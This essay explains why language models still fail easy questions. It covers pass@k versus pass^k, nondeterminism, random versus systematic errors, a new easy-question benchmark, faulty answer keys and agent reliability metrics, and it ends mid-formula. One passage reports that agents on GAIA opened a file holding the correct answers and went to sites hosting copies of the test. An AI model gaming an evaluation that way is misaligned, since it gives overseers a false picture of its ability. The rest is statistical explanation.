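# Why language models still fail easy questions, and whether majority voting is worth its cost

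## What reliability means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a question or instruction (the prompt). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model is reliable on a question if it answers correctly on every attempt, even when the wording changes in harmless ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one customer who writes "cancel my subscription" and another who writes "end my plan". A system that serves only the first customer is of little use to a business.

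The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than they are reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several of these models, from different companies, get it wrong. Yet language models have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, and have contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Kelly and colleagues distinguish a "capability ceiling" from a "reliability floor", and argue that standard tests measure the ceiling and hide the floor. A model that miscounts the mugs on one attempt may well count them correctly on the next, so a single attempt per question reveals little about its reliability.

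### Why two attempts can differ

A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. One complete answer is a *run*, or sample. If at some point in the mug question the token "four" has probability 0.9 and "five" has 0.1, about nine runs in ten will continue with "four" and the rest with "five". Many current models also write out long reasoning before the final answer, which takes thousands of draws. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single unlikely draw can change the rest of the run.

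*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the chance of "four" in the example rises from 90% to almost 99%, and at T = 2 it drops to 75%. Temperature 0 means always taking the most likely token. Most reasoning models do not let the user control the temperature, according to *Latent Coherence* (2026), a test of seven commercial models.

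A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in theory removes all randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the cause in September 2025. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further splits followed.

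The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The researchers rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts then came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the better of their two versions took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

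None of this makes an answer correct, of course. A model that repeats itself exactly also repeats its mistakes exactly.

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The *success rate* p is the probability that one run answers a given question correctly. Testers estimate p from repeated runs of the question. The main score usually reported, *pass@1*, is the average accuracy when each question is run once, so it is an estimate of the average p over all the questions in the test.

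A pass@1 score from a single run is less precise than it looks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software-repair tasks for agents (models that act through tools over many steps). The pass@1 score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Most papers report a score from one run per task, so a published improvement of two or three points may be noise.

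Two further measures use several runs per question. *Pass@k* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of k runs. *Pass^k*, read "pass hat k", is the share that it answers correctly in all k. For a single question with success rate p and independent runs, the formulas are short:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is one minus the probability that all k runs fail, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. At k = 1 both equal p, the success rate of a single run, but the gap between them grows quickly with k. With p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%, so the model fails at least once in about a third of all sets of four runs. Raising p to 0.99 lifts pass^4 to 96.1%. When errors are rare, the chance of at least one error in k runs is roughly k times the chance of an error in one run, so a pass^4 of 99% requires a single-run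 success rate of about 99.75%.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. At the same rate over ten runs, the chance of at least one success (pass@10) is almost 100%, while the chance that all ten succeed (pass^10) is below 6%. The guide recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for products whose users expect the right result every time.

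Pass@k comes from code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took it from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues to test Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, on 164 short problems. Each problem came with unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a program does what it should. A programmer can therefore generate a hundred candidates, run them all, keep one that passes and discard the rest without harm. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one candidate per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

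Success rates varied widely between problems. Codex had a success rate of 0.9 on adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 on a sum over selected list elements, and 0.005 on undoing a simple scrambling of a string. On the string problem, a hundred runs have a 39% chance of producing at least one working program, but the chance of four successes in a row is less than one in a billion. The best temperature also depended on the measure. For one of the smaller versions of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of attempts is more likely to contain one that works.

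Using pass@k in effect assumes that someone can pick out the right answer afterwards. The mug question has no unit test to identify it, and a user who could tell which of four answers was right would have little need to ask the question.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a newer measure, pass^k, for customer service, where a company needs the same request to end the same way for every customer. In the benchmark, a second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle or change a flight. The agent has to follow the shop's or airline's rules, and the test compares the final state of the database with the only correct one. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

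### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of runs

The plainest way to measure pass^k is to run every question exactly k times and count the questions with no failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) takes this approach with agents that operate a computer, and counts a task as "consistently solved" only if every run succeeds. Testers who have more than k runs can make better use of them. If c of n runs were correct, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for that question as

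C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Take six runs, five of them correct, and k = 4. There are 15 ways to choose four runs out of six, and 5 of them avoid the wrong run, so the estimate is 5/15, or one third. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which here gives 100%, since any four of the six runs include a correct one.

Putting the observed rate of 5/6 straight into p^k gives 48% for k = 4, but on average this shortcut gives too high an estimate. Chen and colleagues worked out the corresponding problem for pass@k, where the shortcut gives too low an estimate. The shortcut amounts to drawing k runs from the pool and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same run can turn up twice. Four such draws therefore tend to be more alike than four fresh runs would be, which makes "all correct" seem too likely and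 "at least one correct" not likely enough.

The counting estimate has no such bias, but it is crude for any one question. With six runs and k = 4, it can only be 0, 1/15, 1/3 or 1. It becomes informative when averaged over many questions.

### Random and systematic errors

*Claw-Eval* (2026), another benchmark for agents, treats pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. A wide gap between them means that a model can do a task but does not do it consistently. Pass@1 sits between the two and cannot show how wide the gap is. For example, two models could both score 90% on a test of 100 questions, where Model A has a 0.9 chance of answering each question correctly, while Model B always answers the same 90 correctly and always fails the other ten.

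| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 65.6% | 90% |

Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about agents, that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Users of Model B can learn which questions not to ask it. Model A's failures have no pattern to learn, but asking the same question again usually helps.

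Real models lie between these extremes, and the *τ-bench* figures show roughly where. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% success rate on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured value was about 25%, so the failures must have been concentrated on some tasks while the model solved others nearly every time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that when success rates vary, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k. A large difference between the two suggests that runs should not all be treated as draws with one common p. Because success rates can vary in this way, nobody can work out a model's pass^k from its pass@1.

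A model's wrong answers are of two kinds. A *random error* is a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right. A *systematic error* is a wrong answer that is also the model's most common answer to the question. Suppose a model is asked ten times to count the mugs, and the correct answer is four. If it answers "four" eight times, "three" once and "five" once, the two mistakes are random. If it answers "five" seven times and "four" three times, the seven mistakes are systematic. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, hardly separates the two cases, since a success rate of 0.3 still gives a pass@4 of 76%. A measure of consistency alone can also mislead. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task, and this gives the highest score both to a model that is always right and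 to one that is always wrong.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction using terms from statistics. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter among answers. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model never departs from its average behaviour, and a value of 1 means all its errors are inconsistent.

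*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that this measure roughly equals the number of runs that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that differ from the correct one. For the first set of mug answers, that is 2/2, or 100%. For the second, it is 3/7, or 43%, even though all seven wrong runs gave the same answer, because the three correct runs count as departures from the most common answer, "five". The measure describes the make-up of the error but not its size, so a model that errs once in a thousand runs can score 100%.

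*Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, means running the model k times on the same question and returning the most frequent final answer. It works only if the most common answer is correct. It can correct random errors, because the correct runs outnumber the wrong ones, but on a question with a systematic error the most frequent answer tends to be wrong.

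## How often current models still fail easy questions

Humanity's First Exam, the test with the coffee mugs, is the most recent measure of how often leading models get easy questions wrong. Google DeepMind released it on 24 November 2026, with a leaderboard on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Kelly and colleagues ran its 544 prompts on 18 models, including some of the smaller, faster versions that companies sell alongside their largest ones.

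### Where the questions came from

Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared posts on X and Reddit showing newly released models making elementary mistakes. They added public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams, then sorted the resulting 500 trial prompts into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, naming colours or keeping to a required format. For each ability, they wrote new questions that models could not have seen in training.

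Each new question, or seed, had to test only one ability, so that a failure would point to a particular weakness. It also had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models had to fail it at least once in four runs. The models in this calibration panel were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The work took place in May and June 2026, and 321 seeds met every requirement.

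The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, covering 20 of the 23 abilities. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

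Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 79 prompt families with pictures and 57 with text alone. Only three families test plain arithmetic, while 13 test whether a model can follow strict instructions about format or what to leave out. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private so companies cannot train their models on them.

### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

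Each model answered every prompt six times, for a total of 3,264 answers per model. The models had no web search, no ability to run code, and no system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the user's question).

The exam's strictest measure, *family pass^4*, extends pass^4 from a single prompt to a whole family. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four runs, or 16 correct answers out of 16. Faisal describes a more lenient measure, *family pass@4*, as the share of families that a model solves at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap.

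The top five models all scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1, which measures single answers, and 100% on family pass@4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest pass@1 at 97.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 97.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 96.8%.

The same five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, scored lowest of the five, at 80.5%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Sol was again second and Neon third. Google's flagship was therefore less reliable than another Google model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

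The Family Reliability Gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1. Nearly all of this variation comes from family pass^4. Across 12 representative models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, while family pass@4 stayed between 98.5% and 100%. It is therefore almost impossible to tell the best model from the worst using family pass@4 alone.

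Some of the differences in rank are uncertain, even though the scores are reported to one decimal place. With 136 families, the usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of four or five points either way on Astra's 92.4%, and nearly seven on Carbon's 80.5%. Kelly and colleagues calculate their own margins by drawing 136 families at random from the exam, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score, which they do 10,000 times. They resample whole families because the four prompts in a family are similar, so the results on them aren't independent.

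The 92.4% means that the best model fails about one *family* of questions in thirteen, and each family takes 16 answers. Rojas misreads this as one question in thirteen. For a user who asks one of these questions once, Astra's error rate is 2.2%, or about one answer in 45.

### A few families account for most of the errors

A calculation made here from the published scores shows that Astra's errors are far from evenly spread. Suppose that every answer had the same 2.2% chance of being wrong, independently of all the others. The chance of 16 correct answers in a row would then be

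0.978^16 ≈ 0.70

so Astra would have cleared about 70% of the families. It cleared 92.4%. Under independence about 41 of the 136 families would have contained an error, and the actual number was equivalent to about ten.

The total number of errors is the same in both cases, so when fewer families fail, each must contain more errors. An error rate of 2.2% produces about 48 wrong answers in 136 sets of 16, which is little more than one per failed family if 41 families fail and between four and five if ten do. If the errors were clustered as tightly as possible, Astra would get every answer wrong in three families, and family pass^4 would be 97.8%, the same as pass@1. The observed figure is much closer to 97.8% than to 70%.

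Carbon shows the same pattern less strongly. Its pass@1 was between 96% and 98%. If its errors were independent, its family pass^4 would have been between 52% and 72%, but it scored 80.5%. For both models, whether an answer is wrong depends more on the question than on chance. Astra answers most of the exam correctly every time but often fails on a small number of questions.

The calculation shows which families contain errors, but not how the errors are distributed within a family. If Astra gets four of 16 answers wrong in a family of four prompts, it might always fail one prompt and always solve the other three, which would be a systematic error. Or it might answer each prompt correctly three times in four, in which case the errors would be random. Both cases produce the same pass@1 and family pass^4.

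If family pass@4 requires at least one correct answer to each of the four prompts, a score of 100% would show that a model can solve every prompt at least some of the time. If it requires only one correct answer anywhere in the family, a model could fail the same prompt every time and still score 100%. The weakest model's result fits the second reading better. It cleared fewer than one family in five but scored almost 99% on family pass@4, and it would be surprising if such a model could solve nearly every prompt in the exam even occasionally. On the second reading, the Family Reliability Gap includes both random error on the same prompt and consistent failure on one variation.

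### Images, and what longer reasoning adds

Mistakes in visual perception make up 73% of all wrong answers. The model misjudged a position, direction or path in the picture in 31% of wrong answers, and it miscounted distinct objects in 23%.

Part of this imbalance arises because 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, include an image. Even so, if at least 73% of the errors fall on those prompts, their error rate is at least about twice that of text-only prompts. The share may also describe weak models better than strong ones, because a model that passes only a fifth of the families contributes many more wrong answers to the total than Astra does.

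Kelly and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning helps. Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they write out before they answer. Higher settings use more test-time compute (computation spent while answering). Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A model can recheck its steps when it works through a rule one symbol at a time, but if it has misread the colour of a letter, it may keep reasoning from the wrong colour.

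A leaderboard score applies to a model at a particular setting, and, as Rojas points out, the ranking can change as companies adjust how much computation their models use per answer. Letting a model think for longer is the most obvious way to make it more reliable, but it works least well on the kind of question that causes most of the errors. Majority voting may do better on images, depending on whether the visual mistakes are random.

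### Are these ordinary easy questions?

Astra's 2.2% error rate on this exam is not an estimate of its error rate on all easy questions. The exam includes only seeds that at least one of the five models on the calibration panel failed in at least one run.

Such a filter can multiply the error rate several times over without anyone choosing a hard question. If five models each answer a question four times, the question passes the filter when at least one of the 20 answers is wrong. A question with a 10% chance of error on each attempt has an 88% chance of passing. At an error rate of 1% the chance is 18%, and at 0.1% it is 2%. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 easy questions, where models fail 9,000 of them once in a thousand attempts and the other 1,000 once in ten, the average error rate is about 1.1%. Among the questions that pass the filter, it is about 8.3%.

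The effect is weaker for the models at the top of the table, for two reasons. Astra, Sol and Fable 5.2 were not on the panel, so the filter did not select questions based on their failures. Some seeds will also have passed the filter because of a single unlucky run that would rarely happen again. But newer models probably share many weaknesses with older ones, and the filter favours questions that expose those weaknesses.

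The mix of models on the panel could also affect the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models on it, which gave each company's models eight chances to let a question into the exam, while OpenAI's only model, GPT-5.5, had four. If models share weak spots with their predecessors, the exam may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. The published scores can't show whether this happened, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 92.4% and 73.7%.

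Kelly and colleagues list failure on the panel among the requirements for a seed, and explain that this filter removes tasks that models have already mastered. The filter suits their purpose, because a test on which every model scores 99.9% would need tens of thousands of questions to show any difference between them. It also doesn't undermine their main claim, that standard scores hide unreliability. But the exam cannot provide the error rate that a user should expect on everyday questions, which is probably a good deal lower than on the exam. Later versions will have the same limitation, since Google is running a competition until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

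The comparison with people also needs care, because the selection of questions favoured the human raters. Four raters answered the seeds independently, and a seed stayed in the exam only if at least three of them got it right. This removed questions that people found difficult, while the exam kept questions that models had failed. Even so, the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, according to Faisal, which is seven points below the pass@1 of Astra, the best model.

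The human average of 90.8% is not comparable to the 92.4%, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. A person who answers the same question four times will usually remember the earlier answer, so it is unclear what a fair human score on family pass^4 would be. The 90.8% does show that "easy" in this exam means easy for most people most of the time. If the average refers to the seeds that stayed in, then on more than a third of those seeds, one of the four raters was wrong.

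### Faulty answer keys

When a human rater or a model disagrees with the official answer, they may have made a mistake, but the question may also be ambiguous or the official answer wrong. A faulty answer key would also produce the clustering described above, with a few prompts marked wrong on every run while the prompts around them are marked correct. This becomes a serious problem at very high accuracy, because a handful of bad questions can cause more recorded failures than real errors do.

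Researchers usually stop using a benchmark once models score 90% to 95%, because they assume the remaining errors come from mistakes in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using 15 well-known benchmarks that cover arithmetic, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images.

To avoid reading thousands of questions by hand, the researchers gave each question to several leading models and inspected every case in which at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected the key when it was wrong and the question was sound, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They call the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible.

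The faults in the questions were often obvious. One question in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, begins with ten cow stalls and later refers to twenty. Another, from a high-school mathematics test, asks about a curve but leaves out its equations. In SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes deliberately unanswerable questions, someone had changed "is" to "isn't" in a question about gender income inequality in Bahrain, so it asked what the inequality isn't. Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions in the sample and corrected the answer to one more.

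The table shows the average number of errors per model on eight of the benchmarks, before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Errors before | Errors after | Share due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic problems | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| MMLU High School Math | School mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |
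| Object Counting | Counting listed objects | 6.3 | 4.8 | 24% |
| TabFact | Checking claims against a table | 17.3 | 4.3 | 75% |
| HotpotQA | Reading comprehension | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading comprehension | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Vendrow and colleagues calculated the share of apparent failures caused by errors in the test for 14 of the 15 benchmarks, leaving out the one with images. The share was more than half in eight of the 14. Excluding these failures reduced the average number of errors per model, summed across the benchmarks, from 216 to 81, a drop of about five-eighths. The share was lowest on the logic tests, two of which had no faulty questions because a program had generated them.

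The method misses a faulty question if every model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key. Nobody inspects the question, and the wrong answers count as correct. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their count of faulty questions as a lower bound.

The remaining errors were real, since the researchers had checked each one by hand. They tested 24 models that were current in January 2025. The best, OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting, made 13 errors on the 2,752 cleaned text questions, or about 0.5%. The weakest, Mistral Small, made 275, or 10%. Most models made no errors on the three simplest arithmetic sets, but almost every model made at least one error on almost every other set.

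One question describes a person who could not find a spoon, stirred the coffee with a pen, and regretted it because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Several models also made a systematic error when Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, naming the first event more than 85% of the time.

Many questions in the cleaned sets were drawn at random from existing tests rather than picked because models failed them, so these sets are closer to ordinary easy questions than Humanity's First Exam is. The best model of early 2025 had an error rate of 0.5% on them, which suggests how much the later exam's filter may raise its figures, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways too. The cleaned sets also support the finding about images. On 248 cleaned picture questions, o1 made ten errors (4%), about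 eight times its error rate on text.

Even a perfect score on a small test proves little about reliability. On the three simplest arithmetic sets, o1 answered all 421 questions correctly, but a model with a true error rate of 0.7% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A tester needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and an error-free answer key, to show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than once in a thousand answers.

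Humanity's First Exam has some protection against wrong answer keys, because at least three of the four raters had to independently reach the official answer to each seed. Faisal reports this check for the 136 seeds, and the other 408 prompts are variations on them. Just 12 prompts with wrong answer keys could account for Astra's entire 2.2%.

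## Whether reliability improves more slowly than accuracy

Humanity's First Exam compares models at a single moment, so it cannot show whether reliability is catching up with accuracy. Showing that requires giving the same test to older and newer models. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy. How much this matters to a user depends on what the reliability score includes and on the scale of the comparison.

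### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The researchers ran each model as an agent on two benchmarks. The first, τ-bench, tests customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The second, GAIA, tests general assistants on tasks that require web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps. The researchers used its 165-task validation set.

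Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 if the model allowed it. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They then computed twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources |
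| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

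The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide rare but severe harm. The Brier score is the only measure of predictability, so it makes up a third of the overall score. Consistency of outcomes across five runs makes up only a ninth, and so does sensitivity to wording.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but say that difficulty or the test procedure may also contribute. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and rule violations became rarer. Outcome consistency remained low, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

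Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public website, reports that the 2026 models it added were all clearly more accurate than earlier ones. Their reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The Princeton team also closed several leaks in the GAIA setup. Agents had been able to open a file that contained the correct answer, and many had gone straight to websites that host copies of the test.

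The tracker's leaderboard lists 15 agents, with accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy and reliability have a correlation of 0.92, but an agent that is ten percentage points more accurate scores only about 0.026 higher on reliability, on average.

This shallow slope is partly due to how the score is calculated. Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks both with and without tool failures therefore gets the maximum score on that metric. Every agent on the leaderboard has a robustness score between 0.84 and 0.99, so a third of the total score had little room to improve from the start.

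Most of the growth in reliability comes from predictability, which is measured by the Brier score. Overall reliability rises by 0.16 from the least to the most accurate agent, and the Brier score accounts for about four-fifths of that. The Brier score here is one minus the average squared difference between stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (0 or 1). If an agent always claims to be certain, its Brier score equals its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can score as more predictable just by succeeding more often.

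These features don't explain the whole lag. Reliability still improves less than accuracy when each gain is measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. The most accurate agent's shortfall in accuracy is a quarter of the least accurate agent's, while its shortfall in reliability is half as large.

### Consistent failure counts as consistency

The outcome metric, (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, needs a closer look, because it is the one closest to reliability in the ordinary sense. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0, the lowest value. At 0.9 it gives 0.8², or 0.64, and at 0.98 it gives 0.96², or 0.92. At p = 0 it gives 1, the same as for a perfect agent. (With only five runs, a task with p = 0.5 scores 0.2 on average, because chance makes some sets of five lopsided.)

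An earlier version of the metric scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, because it estimated the variance incorrectly. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as two. Readers of the preprint noticed the error, and Princeton University's tracker uses the corrected formula, which gives four out of five a score of 0.36.

The formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success, because Rabanser and colleagues want to separate consistency from accuracy. But this makes the trend over time hard to interpret. Suppose an old model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 50. A new model always solves the first 50 and solves each of the others half the time. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, and pass^4 from 50% to 53%. The consistency score falls from 1 to 0.5, although the new model is at least as good on every task.

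Something like this probably happens on the leaderboard. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. The least consistent agent, at 0.55, is right half the time. One of the paper's more surprising findings is that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. The same effect offers another explanation, since small models may fail more tasks every time.

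The published figures make it possible to take the consistent failures out again. If accuracy and consistency describe the same five runs, some algebra gives

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − consistency)

Dividing pass^2 by accuracy gives the chance that a second run succeeds when the first one did. The table gives this chance for six of the 15 agents.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | Chance of repeating a success |
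|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 10% | 63% |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 18% | 65% |
| 49.9% | 0.67 | 40% | 79% |
| 62.2% | 0.69 | 53% | 84% |
| 71.1% | 0.71 | 62% | 87% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 75% | 94% |

Outcome consistency is almost the same in the top and bottom rows, but the chance of repeating a success rises from 63% to 94%. More accurate agents are far more dependable on the tasks they can do, and the consistency score does not show most of that improvement. Even the best agent fails about one time in 17 when it repeats a task it has completed, and the researchers note that the settings used may overstate the reliability of agents in normal use.

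Rewording a request also makes agents less reliable. The most accurate agent has a prompt robustness of 0.90, meaning it loses about a tenth of its successes when the same request is worded differently. The least accurate agent scores 0.83, so a large difference in accuracy goes with a small difference in prompt robustness.

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from that point and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing. Their argument is fair for open-ended agent tasks, but accuracy and reliability are much harder to distinguish on easy questions, where the best models already exceed 97% accuracy.

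### Points, error rates and pass^k

When accuracy is close to 100%, the choice of scale alone can make the same progress look fast or slow. If three successive models each make half as many errors as the one before, the error rate falls by 50% each time, but accuracy rises by fewer percentage points with each model.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on every question | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
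| Errors per 1,000 answers | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| pass^4 | 65.6% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| pass^16 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 66.7% |

If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%, the gain shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.5, but the error rate halves each time. On pass^16, the two steps add 25 and 23 points, which looks like rapid and nearly steady improvement. Small differences in accuracy grow when every answer must be correct, which is also why models with almost the same pass@1 can be far apart on family pass^4 in Humanity's First Exam.

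The right scale depends on the use. If a company pays a fixed sum for each wrong answer, percentage points are the natural measure, and the second halving is worth half as much as the first. If it wants to know how long a system can run before making an error, the average number of answers per error matters more, and this doubles each time, from 10 to 20 to 40.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the problem is general. Calling progress fast or slow requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature, and no such scale exists for AI. Benchmark scores can usually put two models in the right order, but *General capability* also explains that a small gain in score may correspond to a large gain in ability, or the reverse. The claim that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy compares the speeds of two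 quantities on different scales, so the objection applies to both.

A cleaner comparison would report both pass@1 and pass^k for a series of models on one test, but such series are rare. *AI's Reliability Gap*, which argues that reliability will probably keep lagging, notes that Epoch AI's widely used index of model capabilities includes no benchmark that reports pass^k. The essay acknowledges that there is even less evidence on how reliability grows than on how capability does.

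A model's average success rate on single attempts (pass@1) is a poor guide to how often it succeeds on every one of several attempts (pass^k). On a banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scores about 37% on pass@1 and 21% on pass^4. If every task had the same success rate, pass^4 would be about 2%, so the failures must be concentrated on some tasks, as GPT-4o's were on the original test. On TaxBench, which uses real tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 78% on single attempts and 29% on pass^5, which matches 0.78⁵ to the nearest percent. Either the failures are spread unusually evenly across the tasks, or someone calculated the 29% from the 78% instead of measuring it.

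### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has measured successive models at two success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the *time horizon*, which is based on how long human experts need for the same tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the estimated time an expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing, though the model may work much faster. The 80% horizon uses tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing, and it is always shorter.

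Both come from one curve. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the team runs each task six times and fits a logistic curve of success against human time. With time on a logarithmic scale, the probability of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

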